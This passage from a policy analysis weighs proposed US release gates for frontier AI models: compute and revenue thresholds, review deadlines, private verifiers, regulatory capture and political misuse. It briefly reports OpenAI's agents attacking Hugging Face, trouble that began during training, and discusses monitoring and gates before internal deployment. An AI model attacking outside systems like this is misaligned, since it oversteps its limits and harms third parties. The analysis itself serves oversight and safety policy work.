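None of these designs would let the Critical rating alone determine whether a model can be released. FRONTIER's verifiers would judge whether safeguards had reduced the risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. That is sensible, but no test directly measures the chance of a catastrophe, so two careful verifiers could easily disagree.

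### Which models a gate would cover

The July version of FRONTIER covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as the state laws do, and sorts their developers by revenue and spending over three years. A "large" developer must have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one must have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Only very large developers would have to hire a verifier.

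A developer must meet both tests, which leaves a gap. A company could spend $20 billion of its investors' money on a powerful model, use it only for its own research and sell almost nothing. It would not count even as a large developer, and no outsider would have to assess the model. The Secretary could still issue an emergency order, but would have less information to base it on.

The bill would also let the regulator raise these thresholds but not lower them. Developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. If they learned to build an equally dangerous model with 10²⁵ operations, the regulator could not extend the rules to it without a new law.

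Sexton would define covered models by capability as well as computing power. This fits the evidence on danger better, but someone would have to test a model to find out whether it needs testing. A short screening test could solve this, with a full review only for models that score above a set level. OpenAI's blueprint does not define its threshold.

### A review that cannot block

OpenAI's blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, proposes that once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, the law should require an evaluation of the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

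In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that "mandatory" here means something closer to "advisory." Published findings and the possibility of being sued put pressure on a developer, which Khan thinks is enough for most risks. For the worst risks, relying on this pressure is the weakest point in the design, because a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack.

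Under the deadline, any models CAISI can't review in time are released unreviewed, so the rule is weakest when many models arrive at once. As a hypothetical example, suppose CAISI can run two reviews at a time and each takes 30 days, so it finishes about 24 a year. If developers submit 30 models a year, about six would be released unreviewed.

- *If a missed deadline lets the model ship*, at least six models a year go out without a finished review.
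- *If the developer has to wait*, every model gets a review, but the queue grows by six models a year. By the end of the first year, a new model waits about three months for its review to begin.

If CAISI has too little capacity to test models, the public is harmed under a rule that lets developers release when the review period ends, and developers are harmed under a rule that makes them wait for the review. The choice of rule also affects who will defend CAISI's budget. Developers have a good reason to ask Congress for more testers if they must wait for a review, but little reason if they can release when time runs out.

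Releases also come in clusters. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol was due at about the same time, so three models would have needed the two review slots.

An overloaded tester can also meet every deadline by testing less. UK AISI found that a small token budget made models' hacking ability, measured by the length of task they could complete, look about seven times lower. A law that required only that reviews finish on time would allow reduced testing, so it would also need to set a minimum effort.

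Khan suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission. That is better than either extreme, provided the countdown pauses whenever the developer is slow to supply access or documents. Otherwise a developer could use up the time by answering questions late.

CAISI's budget is $15 million a year. Sexton wants at least $100 million, which the original Great American AI Act draft and the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, also proposed. That is no more than the usage credits Anthropic promised to Project Glasswing. Khan expects the main expense to be staff rather than computing, because the experts CAISI needs can earn far more at the companies they would be testing. Secure computers for classified work would also be expensive. More money would help, but CAISI could not hire and organize a large testing staff within a few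 months.

### Government testers or private ones

Supporters of private verifiers argue that nobody yet knows how to test for some of the worst dangers, and that competing firms will find out faster than an agency following fixed rules. The Washington Examiner article gives this reason why Congress shouldn't just fund CAISI to run the tests: "Because the tests don't exist yet." Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, makes a similar argument for a competitive market in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

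This argument is fairly strong for loss of control, where evaluators are still working out what to measure. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because a government institute built the hardest public test, with a private company's help. Khan also notes that governments usually turn to private assessors when officials have too much work to handle, which is hardly the case here, with only about five leading American developers. Government testers could also use classified information about weapons and hackers more easily than private ones, although the agencies that hold it would first need to arrange clearances and ways to share it.

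Private verifiers have a conflict of interest because the developers pay them. If five developers split the market evenly, a verifier that loses one client loses a fifth of its possible business. Anthropic's draft would forbid payment that depends on the result, but a developer could still hire a more lenient verifier next time. A regulator could prevent this by assigning verifiers to developers and rotating the assignments.

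Under FRONTIER's July text, a verifier would lose its license if models it had assessed turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, but only when failures are discovered, and a rare catastrophe may not happen until years after a careless assessment. A nervous verifier might also protect itself by listing every conceivable problem, which would make its reports less useful.

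### Regulatory capture

Opponents fear that the regulated companies will end up controlling the regulator, and Khan worries specifically about their influence over measurement. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its methods together with developers, partly from data they supply. A company could then weaken the rules by influencing a benchmark, without any change to the law, and the result would carry the government's authority.

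Developers could also influence an evaluator through its staff. A competent evaluator needs people who have worked at leading AI companies, and many of them will expect to go back. Waiting periods and rules against judging a former employer would help. A complete ban on hiring from these companies would exclude many of the people best able to run the tests, and CAISI has already lost one director over ties to a developer.

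Khan proposes letting companies contribute, but wants the methods to be published and checked by outsiders, with the agency making the final decision on them. Test questions could stay secret under this proposal if independent experts could inspect them. FRONTIER's July text would also have Congress's auditors report every year on how independent the verifiers were.

The risk that developers might influence a regulator should be weighed against the control they already have without a gate. They currently write their own frameworks, set their own thresholds and usually judge their own results. But a captured agency could be worse in one respect, because people may trust a government approval more than a company's promise.

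### Small developers

A large company can spread the cost of tests, lawyers and delays over billions in revenue. Khan compares the requirements to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it is about to compete with the leaders. If compliance is expensive enough, the law protects existing companies from new rivals, which may be one reason those companies support it.

The sponsors of FRONTIER reply that the bill would affect very few companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who backed the July bill, said it focused "only on the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A company that has spent $10 billion on AI development can afford a verifier. The objection is therefore weak against FRONTIER, though it would be much stronger against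 a gate for every AI product.

Exempting small developers also carries risks, because an inexpensive specialized biology model can be dangerous and a small company may have few people working on security. The government could run the tests at its own expense when a cheap model shows a dangerous ability. This would protect competition better than an exemption, but it would give CAISI more work.

### Political misuse

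Officials who can block a model's release could use that power to punish critics or favor allies. Sexton, who supports a release gate, concedes that putting this power directly in the executive branch would invite White House interference. The concern is more than theoretical, because in June 2026 the administration shut down Claude Fable 5 without giving its maker a detailed reason.

Supporters reply that the government already has this power. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration's actions in 2026 together amount to a licensing system, despite an executive order that disclaims one. In June, a bipartisan group of House members asked the Commerce Department what standards and evidence it had used, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo. In August, senators were still asking which agencies would decide such cases and under what legal powers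 (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). A statute could settle these questions before the next dispute.

FRONTIER's July text shows what the limits might look like. The Secretary would have to state the basis for an order and what the developer must do to have it lifted. If the developer demanded a quick hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order there, and the developer could then go to court. The letter that took Fable 5 offline would not have met these conditions. But the bill would require this procedure only for orders based on imminent catastrophic risk, so an official might try to avoid it by citing export controls again.

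A licensing system such as MONITOR is easier to misuse than an emergency order in one way, because an official may be able to harm a company just by being slow, without having to act and give reasons. A firm deadline limits this, which is the best argument for OpenAI's proposal on deadlines, but automatic release if the agency misses the deadline is a serious drawback when the model is dangerous. A court that could order the agency to decide within days would protect developers without that risk.

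### Models from abroad

An American release gate would not stop a Chinese company from publishing an open-weight model. If American developers have to wait and foreign ones do not, customers may move to models with weaker safeguards, and attackers can use those models regardless of what Congress decides. Even an American developer escapes much of the oversight once it publishes its weights. Khan notes that the developer can no longer see how people use the model, so a duty to report incidents would accomplish little.

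FRONTIER's July text covers companies operating in interstate or foreign commerce, which could include foreign developers that do business in the United States. Regulators could fine such a company or restrict its services, but they could not retrieve files that people had already downloaded.

This objection limits what a gate can achieve, but a gate would still be useful. Open-weight models have been trailing the leading models in hacking ability by some months, so new dangers generally appear first in models subject to American law. A gate on those models would give defenders time to prepare before open-weight versions arrive. The argument for a gate would be much weaker if foreign open-weight models caught up, because the gate would then delay only the better-protected products.

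### Gates that close too late

A model can cause harm before anyone outside the company has used it. For example, a gate at public release would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face. Some opponents therefore regard a gate as an expensive precaution that comes too late.

ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate in September to require more examination of models before developers deploy them, "both internally and externally." SAFE would require this. It would also let CAISI set limits on how fast a developer's models improve and require a stated level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret these provisions as allowing CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Amodei's November essay suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

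A gate before wide internal use is harder to run than one before public release. Training produces many versions of a model, and a rule can't ban all use before testing because staff have to use a version to find out what it can do. The rule could let a small, isolated team test the model, then require a review before the company gives it to most of its staff or connects it to important systems. Evaluators who already work inside the company could do this review much faster than outsiders who need a new contract for each model. But they would see company secrets and grow close to the people they oversee, so they would need strict security rules and would have to be rotated regularly.

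Even SAFE's test before internal deployment might have come too late to prevent the incident at OpenAI, because the trouble began during training. Monitoring would have had a better chance of catching it. The July FRONTIER text could also have helped if someone had reported the early warnings, since its emergency orders could stop development as well as release.

### Medicines, aircraft and cars

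Supporters often say that AI should have to pass the same kind of check as other dangerous products. Sexton names cars, medicines and nuclear technology. Cars are a poor example, because American manufacturers certify their own new cars as meeting federal standards, and the regulator mostly checks afterwards. This system is closer to California's SB 53 than to a release gate.

Medicines are a better comparison. A drug company has to show the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. The company runs most of the trials and the agency examines the evidence. If the agency misses its target date, the drug stays off the market. Human trials, however, can usually start 30 days after the company applies unless the agency objects, because the first trials are small and closely supervised.

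An AI law could combine the two defaults in the same way. If the tester ran out of time, the developer could release the model only to a limited group of approved users. This would reduce the burden of delay without making a dangerous model available to the public. It would work well for hosted models but not for open-weight models, because a developer who shares weights with a limited group can't count on them staying there.

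The comparison with drug approval also fails in other ways. A developer can change a model every week or connect it to new tools, whereas a pill stays the same after approval. A drug trial measures effects on patients with a particular disease, but a general model has millions of uses, and its worst harm may depend on a skilled attacker who adapts to its defenses. Drug regulators also work slowly. Sexton cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in 2026, after people in Europe and Asia had used it for years. An AI model would be obsolete after a similar delay.

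Aircraft certification shows what can go wrong with delegated testing. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies each new type of airliner before it carries passengers, but lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking. It certified Boeing's 737 MAX this way, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Investigators found that Boeing had not fully explained to the agency the flight-control software involved. Private AI verifiers could have the same difficulty if they depended on developers for information, so access to unredacted records matters as much as formal independence.

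An aviation regulator can draw on decades of crash investigations and can ground every aircraft of a type within hours. An AI regulator could order a developer to switch off a hosted model nearly as quickly, but most of the knowledge about how models fail is only a few years old.

### What surveys say

In Transformer's series on the 2028 election, Hashim and colleagues report a poll which found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. That isn't the same as supporting required testing, because some voters could want a slowdown but not trust tests, and others could want only testing.

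Expert surveys provide only indirect evidence on this question. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts to judge a package of safeguards as a whole, so their answers don't show how much a legal duty to test would add.

### How soon a gate could work

Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that senators did not expect any of the pending AI bills to advance. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

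After a bill passed, the government would still have to write the rules and set up an office to implement them. FRONTIER's July text gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write the rules for frameworks and verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes how little the bill does to establish that office. The text creates the Under Secretary's position inside a definition, and the sponsors' section-by-section summary mentions no budget or staff for it.

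SAFE would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete has been doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate continues, the length will grow about 14-fold over those 18 months.
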